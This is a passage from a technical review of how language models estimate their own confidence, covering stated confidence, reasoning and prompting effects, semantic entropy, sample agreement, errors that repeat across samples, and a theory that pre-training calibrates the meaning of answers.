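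Non-reasoning models could also benefit from slow reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of it in the prompt for GLM-4, the non-reasoning counterpart of GLM-Z1, the model's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Forcing reasoning models to think for longer did not reliably bring further improvement.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied the same R1 model on 270 questions about facts and maths. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it short or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, even though they instructed it in the prompt not to overestimate its confidence. The AUROC reached 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and rose as high as 0.88 with more. On factual questions, the AUROC improved even though accuracy did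 not.

They also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy when both used about 220 tokens per question. On factual questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 and semantic entropy, based on ten short answers, had 0.89. On maths the figures were 0.73 and 0.86. However, reasoning also improved accuracy, which over all the questions was 55% with reasoning and 37% when they took the most common of the ten short answers.

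Podolak and Verma concluded that the model has no stored confidence to report and can only estimate its uncertainty by writing out possibilities. To test this, they gave its reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and measured how uncertain GPT-4o-mini was about which answer the first model would choose. At the longest reasoning setting, this uncertainty identified wrong answers about as well as the first model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.85.

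The test shows that the reasoning contains a good deal of information about whether the answer is right. It doesn't rule out the model having another source of confidence, because two signals can be equally accurate without being the same, and the correlation between these two was only 0.57. The second model may also have had an advantage, because the prompt used to create its list of possible answers included an instruction to include the correct one.

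As with GPT-3.5 on maths problems, reasoning can lower ECE by raising accuracy. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had four models play a 50-question game that scored their stated confidence, then put a record of the game in the prompt for new questions and told the models to think step by step. Together these changes cut average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. The step-by-step instruction alone cut it by 0.145 and raised accuracy by 0.143, so higher accuracy could explain most of its benefit. The game record cut ECE by a further 0.036. OpenAI's o3-mini, which already reasoned before answering, gained little from the full method. Its ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.087, but its AUROC worsened from 0.720 to 0.684.

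### Warning a model that it is overconfident

The strongest recent evidence for prompting comes from models acting as judges. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested up to 18 models on three collections of judging tasks. In the main calibration test, ten leading models read a source text and a claim, decided whether the source supported the claim, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The test used 2,700 examples from nine tasks.

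The basic prompt explained what each range of confidence meant. Hsiao added a warning that began "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told the model to look for reasons it might be wrong. Hsiao also added an instruction to argue that the claim was true, then that it was false, before deciding. With both additions, the calibration error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. (Those figures accompany the paper's calibration plot; its results table gives 9.1% and 3.3%.) Calibration error fell on all ten models, though it stayed fairly high for some of the newest. GPT-5.4 went from 12.7% to 9.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 13.1% to 11.2%.

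Hsiao then tested the additions separately. The table shows the average change from the basic prompt, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

| Addition | Calibration error, older models | Calibration error, newer models | Balanced accuracy, older models | Balanced accuracy, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
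| Warning | −4.5 | −3.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Arguing both sides | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Both | −4.5 | −3.1 | −1.8 | +0.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. Arguing both sides mainly spread the stated confidences over more of the scale. The older models' calibration improved more, but their accuracy fell with the full prompt. The newer models became slightly more accurate with it. Hsiao calls the two groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the "pre-2025" group includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025.

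Hsiao also compared stated confidence with a method that uses the token probabilities of a judge's rating. This was possible only on OpenAI models, because Anthropic has never exposed token probabilities for Claude and Google withdrew them from newer versions of Gemini. In the GPT-5 generation, the quality of stated confidence depended less on how much human raters agreed than the quality of token probabilities did. Token probabilities had the advantage in earlier GPT models.

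These results show that prompting can improve a judge's confidence, but judging a supplied text is different from judging one's own factual answer. Hsiao's judges could reread the evidence. A model asked about its own answer to a trivia question usually has only its memory, which may have produced the mistake. Confidence can also depend on who gave the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented multiple-choice answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked for confidence in each case. The models were overconfident in answers presented as their own. A warning that works for a judge therefore needs separate testing on a model's own answers.

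### When the wording changes the number

A model's stated confidence is hard to interpret if it changes with the wording of the question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used three formats to ask small models for their confidence. Confidence on a 0–100 scale had a correlation of only 0.126 with confidence stated in one of the other formats, below the 0.60 that the paper had set as the minimum for treating stated confidence as a stable property of a model.

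Stated confidence was much more stable in other tests. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.986 between stated confidences when the request for an answer was reworded, and 0.913 when the request for confidence was reworded. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. But a high correlation only means that the numbers rise and fall together. If a new prompt lowered every confidence by 20 points, the correlation would still be perfect, but the calibration could be very different.

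The choice of scale can have this kind of effect. Dai and Wang studied it in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), and Hsiao cites their finding that stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number instead of one of ten labelled ranges, the R1 model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, almost as high as the 0.195 of its ordinary counterpart. R1 still had the better AUROC, at 0.806 compared with 0.735, and the other reasoning models for which they report this test also kept their lead.

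The improvement in ranking from reasoning therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of scale, but good calibration often needs a tuned prompt. Asking for several guesses, offering labelled ranges and warning about overconfidence can all bring stated confidence closer to how often the model is right. However, such a warning could make a well-calibrated model underconfident. Finding the right prompt for a particular model requires testing prompts on questions with known answers, which is much easier than training the model but more work than simply asking.

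Not every instruction helps. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding a short approving, critical or irrelevant remark to the prompt raised the models' stated confidence. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

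Capable models can do fairly well with a standard prompt, and several recent ones had an ECE below 0.1 in *ConfidenceBench*. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports less favourable results for leading models that answered questions from evidence and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100. In one condition, its 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave ratings that were more spread out.

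## Confidence from repeated sampling, and why samples can agree on an error

Repeated sampling needs neither a tuned prompt nor graded examples. With free text, a program must group answers that mean the same thing before counting them, and researchers have workable methods for that. The harder problem is that the count only measures how often the model gives an answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

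### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning, whatever their wording. The method has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Take two answers and test whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Put the two in the same group only if the entailment holds in both directions.
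4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get p(c), the probability of meaning c.
5. Compute the entropy of these totals, −Σ p(c) log p(c).

The entropy is zero if all the probability falls on one meaning, and it rises as the probability spreads over more of them. In the earlier example, a model asked for the capital of France gave "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and gave "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon" 0.2 each. The entropy of these four strings is about 1.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Grouping the three versions of Paris leaves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50. In the example's other question, the model was split evenly between "1912" and "1913", so the entropy is 0.69 with or without grouping. Entropy over strings therefore makes the model look less sure of the capital than of the year, and grouping by meaning corrects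 this.

The test runs in both directions because one answer can entail another without meaning the same thing. "In the 1920s" entails "in the early 20th century", but the reverse isn't true. The program also includes the question in each test, since "Paris" on its own isn't a claim. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to detect entailment and checked its results by hand. The model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

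The entropy is an estimate, because nobody can list every possible answer. As printed, the 2023 formula averages −log p(c) over the groups with equal weight, which would give 0.92 for the capital example instead of 0.50. A 2024 version of the method weights each group by its share of the probability. Its "discrete" variant is for models that don't expose token probabilities, and it replaces p(c) with the share of samples in each group. If eight samples answer Paris and two answer Lyon, this variant also gives 0.50.

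On TriviaQA, ten answers to the same question from a 30-billion-parameter base model had an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on this dataset, compared with 0.79 for simply counting the meanings. The gap was larger on CoQA, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and counting had 0.66.

### The errors it was designed to catch

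Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the 2024 version of semantic entropy much more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They ran six chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and simple maths. They withheld any supporting passages to make the questions harder. For each question they graded one answer sampled at a low temperature, then sampled ten more at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy.

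Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts paraphrases as different answers, had 0.691, and P(True) had 0.698 even with solved examples in the prompt. A classifier trained on graded answers had 0.687. It used the model's internal features without changing them, so its low score is weak evidence against training the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues also found this kind of classifier weak on open-ended questions, and got better results by adjusting the model.

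Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people, split the biographies into 150 claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured how well these agreed with the claim. The discrete variant of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True). But when each method was used to discard the 20% of claims it scored worst, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

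The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on might sometimes name the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because of false training data or faulty reasoning, and wrote that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

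They also argued that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in their tests, because the trained classifier, which could in principle detect every kind of error, did worse than a method suited only to confabulations. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have done poorly for other reasons, and it concerns models from 2023.

### Reading agreement as a probability

Semantic entropy ranks questions by how uncertain the model is, but it isn't a probability, so a user can't tell from an entropy of 0.50 nats how often such answers are right. It is also computed for each question rather than each answer, so "Paris" and "Lyon" would get the same score. Sample agreement, the share of samples that match the answer being judged, gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

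Entropy and agreement can rank questions differently. If a model splits its samples evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 and the agreement with either answer is 0.5. If it gives one answer 70% of the time and three others 10% each, the entropy is 0.94 and the agreement with its main answer is 0.7. The second question is therefore less certain by entropy but more certain by agreement.

Kuhn and colleagues said they used AUROC instead of the Brier score because the Brier score would require the total probability of every way to phrase the correct answer. Repeated sampling can estimate this total without listing the phrasings, using the share of samples that have the same meaning, but the estimate is rough when there are few samples. If the model gives a meaning a total probability of 0.8, ten samples will all agree on it about 11% of the time.

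Kapoor and colleagues used this kind of measure as the sampling baseline when they argued for training. The model first gave its main answer by always choosing the most likely token. It then gave ten more with a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Another language model judged which of the ten matched the main answer. One version of the baseline counted the matches, and the other weighted each sample by its length-adjusted likelihood. The two versions had very similar scores, so they reported only the second.

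This baseline's weakness was discrimination, not calibration. But the researchers measured its calibration after temperature scaling, which may have made it look better calibrated than it was. Heavy scaling pulls every confidence towards 50%, so a weak signal can have a low ECE if the model gets about half the questions right.

Sampling methods usually discriminate better than this. Xiong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.73 from five answers, and Podolak and Verma got 0.89 from semantic entropy on factual questions. Kapoor and colleagues chose their sampling settings arbitrarily because trying others would have taken too much computation, and better settings might have improved their result.

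### Temperature and cost

Sampling settings change how often answers agree. At a temperature of zero, all samples are the same, so agreement is 1 on every question and can't distinguish questions the model is sure of from those it isn't. If a model has two possible one-word answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first appears in 94% of samples at a temperature of 0.5 and in 67% at a temperature of 2. A probability estimated from agreement therefore depends on the temperature used.

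Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy had its best AUROC on TriviaQA at a sampling temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures produced too little variety, and higher ones produced too many poor answers. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. Neither result shows which temperature gives the best calibration, because both papers measured how well the method ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct.

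Generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and far more than asking for a single stated percentage. Grouping ten answers can require comparing 45 pairs, while checking each sample against one main answer requires only ten comparisons, but either takes little computation next to generating the answers. Stopping early can reduce the number of samples needed. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) simulated this on stored samples, ending sampling once a consensus had formed. This used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

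### When every sample repeats the mistake

Suppose a model answers "Lyon" ten times out of ten when the correct answer is "Paris". Its semantic entropy is zero and its agreement is 1, the same as if it had answered "Paris" every time. More samples with the same answer would make the mistake look more certain.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the model's main answer. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

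They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three at detecting errors that varied across samples and the worst at detecting errors that repeated. This failure is largely due to how the repeated errors were selected, since entropy must be about zero when all 15 samples agree. The result for P(True) is more informative. P(True) also did worse on repeated errors, but it kept some ability to detect them even though sampling could not reveal them.

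On some tests, a large share of unanimous answers are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong. Ding's study found a similar proportion on hard questions. Its 53 participants, who were taking part in a graduate course, ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. They drew 50 samples for each question, or 265,000 in all. These are the results on GPQA Diamond, where agreement is the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

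| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | Wrong when agreement was at least 80% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 36% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 48% | 0.41 |

Only the second and fourth rows come from the same runs and questions. In those rows, GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than those of the smaller model in its family, but its answers were no more accurate. Agreement still correlated with correctness for every model on both tests, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which also examined GPT-4.1 models on these tests, reports accuracy between 42% and 83% when agreement was high.

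Part of the agreement on GPQA was agreement on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of the questions. The study is also limited because participants wrote their own prompts and did not record model versions, and some of the answer key may be wrong. Ding's small rerun with known versions reproduced the main pattern, in which GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did at equal accuracy.

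If a model's most common answer is wrong, a majority vote reduces accuracy as well as inflating confidence. For example, if a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote among five samples is right only 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and 65.7% for another.

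Reasoning makes a model's errors less frequent but more likely to agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems eight times. For the larger model on a set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 0.30 without reasoning and 0.49 with it. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons of model and test. It also cut the share of problems on which the model was wrong in about half or more of its samples from 37% to 14%. Sampling is therefore less likely to expose the errors that remain after reasoning.

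Some errors by much stronger models still vary between samples. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested leading models on the US law school admission test and reports that, on one 77-question exam, their few errors were the same in all five samples. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, however, voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls that gain negligible, but voting corrected 18 of about 28 mistakes, so disagreement between samples would have flagged many of GPT-5's errors on this set.

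A second model's answers can sometimes reveal an error that the first model repeats. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Ding's results were less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the 46 GPQA questions they shared, and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Having only four options makes such matches more likely, but a comparison that accounted for each model's preferred answer letters predicted only about five.

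### Several right answers, or an unclear question

Sampling can also make a correct answer look doubtful. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might output "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Both answers are right, but the entropy is 0.69 and the agreement is 0.5, the same as when the model's answers were split evenly between 1912 and 1913.

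A model's sampled answers can also agree when a question is underspecified. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested models on 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with too little information to answer. The models almost never asked for clarification. They tended to settle on one reading and answer it consistently, which made them look more certain than they did on questions they simply got wrong.

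The study tested 16 confidence methods on five models. It scored them by how well they picked out answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. In the last column, any answer to an unclear question counted as an error.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
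| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Stated confidence degraded the most when questions had several right answers, though this varied a lot by model. It held up well on GPT-4.1 but collapsed on Llama 3.3 70B, so asking a model for its confidence does not reliably avoid the problem.

Strict grouping can create a similar false disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched. One sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The program put the year and the full date in different groups because a year doesn't entail a date, so it wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) proposes tracking which answers entail or contradict each other, not only whether they are equivalent.

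Long answers make the problem worse, because they are more likely to differ in some detail. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. If all ten answers to a question land in separate groups, the discrete entropy is always 2.30, so it can't rank such questions against each other.

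### Sampling compared with asking

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement between samples with stated confidence in two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked both models 100 TriviaQA questions and kept 99 of them. Each model gave an answer and a confidence together, then estimated in a second request the probability that its answer was true. The researchers call this estimate P(True), although the model wrote it out as a number and they did not read it from token probabilities. Finally, the model answered the question three more times, and agreement was the share of those answers that matched the first.

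| Model and signal | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, stated confidence | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash, P(True) | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash, agreement | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek Flash, average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.032 | 0.973 | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated confidence | 0.048 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, P(True) | 0.075 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
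| Claude Sonnet 5, agreement | 0.144 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.075 | 0.926 | 0.069 |

Agreement between samples was much worse than a single stated confidence at ranking answers, even though it took three extra requests. Averaging the two gave no statistically reliable improvement for either model.

Unanimous errors explain most of DeepSeek Flash's result. All three extra answers agreed with four of its nine errors, so those errors could at best tie with correct answers. That alone limits the AUROC to 0.78, close to the measured 0.765. For Claude Sonnet 5, the extra answers unanimously supported only two of its eight errors, which would allow an AUROC of up to 0.875. Its score was lower because the extra answers often failed to match a correct first answer. Meyer and colleagues compared normalised text and didn't test for entailment,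 so some of these mismatches may have been paraphrases.

These comparisons are fragile because each model made fewer than ten errors. One error accounts for a ninth of DeepSeek Flash's AUROC and an eighth of Claude Sonnet 5's, so moving two errors in the ranking could close the gap between agreement and stated confidence. Ding found a different order in another small test, which used GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19, all with wide margins of error.

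Stated confidence also changed with the wording of the question. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, once as the chance of being right and once as the chance of being wrong. The results differed from the original P(True) by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, which would change whether a system using that threshold accepted them. Both rewordings lowered Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909, while one raised DeepSeek Flash's from 0.920 to 0.944.

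The researchers also had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90.

Correcting the labels changed the trivia results considerably. Automatic matching had marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers as wrong. On inspection, four were right, and the researchers dropped a fifth because its question, about the origin of French fries, is disputed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same check reduced 12 apparent errors to eight. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers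 that automatic matching had accepted would have stayed in the data as correct.

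## The case that pre-training already calibrates the meaning of answers

The GPT-4.1 models in Ding's study, which often agreed on wrong answers, had all been through post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that base models behave differently. In their tests at Apple, when 70% of a base model's sampled answers shared a meaning, that meaning was right about 70% of the time, although nobody had trained the model to estimate its confidence. They also give a mathematical explanation that predicts when this should happen and when it may fail.

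### Semantic confidence

The definition starts with a "collapsing function", B, which takes a question and an answer and returns the answer's class. To study meaning, B is chosen to put answers with the same meaning in the same class, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" both go in the Paris class. The theory covers any choice of B, including one that sorts answers by language or by first letter.

For a question x, the model's probability for class k is the sum of its probabilities for all the answers z in that class:

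π(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with B(x, z) = k

Let k* be the class with the highest total. The semantic confidence is π(k*), and the model counts as correct if the true answer also falls in k*. In the earlier example, three phrasings of Paris had probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic confidence is 0.8. The model is "B-confidence-calibrated" on a set of questions if, for every confidence level v,

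P(true answer is in k* | π(k*) = v) = v.

This is the usual definition of calibration, applied to meanings instead of strings. It covers only the most likely meaning. If a model gives Paris 0.80 and Lyon 0.15, the definition doesn't require second-ranked meanings with probability 0.15 to be right 15% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues considered a version that covers every meaning, but they consider it too strong to expect in general.

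The researchers estimate semantic confidence by sampling. Unlike sample agreement, which can apply to any answer, semantic confidence always applies to the most common one.

### Why miscalibration raises the training loss

Pre-training minimises the logarithmic score. If a model were right only 60% of the time whenever its semantic confidence was 70%, a simple change would lower its loss. The change is to multiply the probability of every answer in the top class by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the top class from 0.7 to 0.6 and preserves the relative probabilities of the phrasings within it.

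The loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the top class is right, and falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. The average loss therefore falls by about 0.023 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model should not have such easy improvements left.

The same calculation works for any confidence v and accuracy a. If we multiply the top class by eᵗ before rescaling, where t can be positive or negative, the average loss changes by

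log(1 − v + v eᵗ) − a t

This function is convex, and its slope at t = 0 is v − a. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero and no value of t lowers the loss. If they differ, a small shift in the right direction lowers it.

The paper's Theorem 7 states that, for every model and every choice of B, the model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind can reduce its loss. A correction can treat each confidence level differently, for example by lowering 70% to 60% and raising 40% to 45%.

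No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the appendix also relates the size of a calibration error to how much correcting it could lower the loss. If the model in the example were right 68% of the time instead of 60%, correcting its confidence would lower the loss by only about 0.001 nats. Because correcting small errors lowers the loss so little, we should expect some of them to survive training.

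The idea builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which proved a similar link for models that predict yes or no. The paper also showed that minimising a proper score doesn't guarantee calibration. Its counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Suppose "no" cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on some scale, and "yes" cases between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0 to the left of the overlap, 0.5 throughout it and 1 to the right. The best S-shaped curve climbs steadily through the overlap, so most of its predictions there differ from 0.5. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce that shape.

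A large neural network can produce far more shapes, yet Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were badly overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to training that fitted small datasets almost perfectly. After such training, there is no easy way to improve the predictions on the training images, but there are still many easy ways to improve those on new images, which are the ones that matter for calibration. Language models learn from far more data, and their developers usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise.

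### What the model must predict before it answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't directly reduce the probability of a whole class of answers. To make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, then of its second, and so on. Theorem 10 in the Apple paper gives the size of each change. The new probability of a candidate token is proportional to

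old probability × [1 + (eᵗ − 1) × g]

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if it continues with that token.

Suppose a model begins its answer with "Paris", "The" or "Lyon". "The" leads to "The capital is Paris" three times out of four and otherwise to "The capital is Lyon". The semantic confidence in Paris is then 0.7. To reduce it to 0.6, the model would have to change its first token as follows:

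| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending on Paris | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.34 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| "Lyon" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

Using the same formula for the later tokens brings the total for Paris to exactly 0.6.

To make this correction, the model must predict its semantic confidence before it writes anything, because that determines t. It must also predict how each possible token would change the chance of ending on the top answer. Both predictions concern its own behaviour, so neither requires information about which answer is right.

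From this the researchers derive their main claim, that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions where it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will produce each meaning. A model seems likely to be able to do this when asked for the capital of France, but unlikely to when given a problem that takes a page of working.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The argument has three links, and only one has a full proof.

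| Link in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict the meaning of its own answers, it can easily learn the correction | Theorem 10 proves that the correction is easy to represent, which is a weaker claim |
| Pre-training leaves no easily learned correction undone | An assumption, with a proof of a related claim about families of neural networks |
| If no such correction would lower the loss, the model is calibrated, and the reverse | Theorem 7 proves this |

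Theorem 10 shows that a small circuit could compute the corrected token probabilities from the original ones and the two predictions, but not that training would find that circuit. The researchers treat the assumption about pre-training as plausible because it is weak. It requires only that no simple change would improve the model, not that the model is the best possible one.

The theory also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text, but models are not pre-trained only on trivia. A model could in principle be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on maths, with the two errors cancelling out over all its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that a model can easily tell a trivia question from a maths problem, so it could correct each error separately and lower its loss further. This reply is reasonable, but it extends the same assumption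 to each kind of question. Support for the argument therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### Base models that answer directly

The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: TriviaQA, grade-school maths from GSM8K, mostly competition-level maths from OpenMathInstruct-2, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

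Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions. The prompt contained five solved examples, and the model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves its trained probabilities unchanged. The examples showed the model whether to respond with a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, on maths only, step-by-step reasoning. Another model extracted the core of each sentence answer. It also grouped the factual answers by meaning. For short or reasoned answers to maths problems, a program extracted the final result and compared the text.

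The researchers used the share of samples in the largest group as the semantic confidence. With 50 samples, this estimate is still fairly noisy, with a standard error of about 0.065 if the true share is 0.7. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces separate bins with a smooth average over nearby confidence levels.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. On competition maths, for example, the calibration errors of Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were at most about 0.03. Calibration was similar whether the answer was a phrase or a full sentence. This fits the theory, in which the model has to predict the meaning of its answer but not the wording.

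Model size also had little effect on calibration. The researchers used accuracy as a proxy for capability and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated on the whole. A weak model can be well calibrated if it gives many different answers to the questions it often gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options.

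### Calibration after post-training

Theorem 7 depends on the logarithmic score. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, still uses this score. Training on human preferences or rewards doesn't, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, but doesn't rule it out.

In the tests, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. When the post-trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters answered competition maths problems directly, their calibration errors ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95. For an error of 0.95, a model must be nearly certain of its answers and get roughly 5% or fewer of them right. That accuracy is so low that I suspect formatting problems contributed. The researchers did have to discard some answers that were meant to be direct because models, especially Qwen's, had written out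 their reasoning.

A comparison of three related models isolates the effect better. It covered the base model Mistral 7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models.

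In their 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They broadened this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The broader wording fits the Mistral result less well, because it also covers supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

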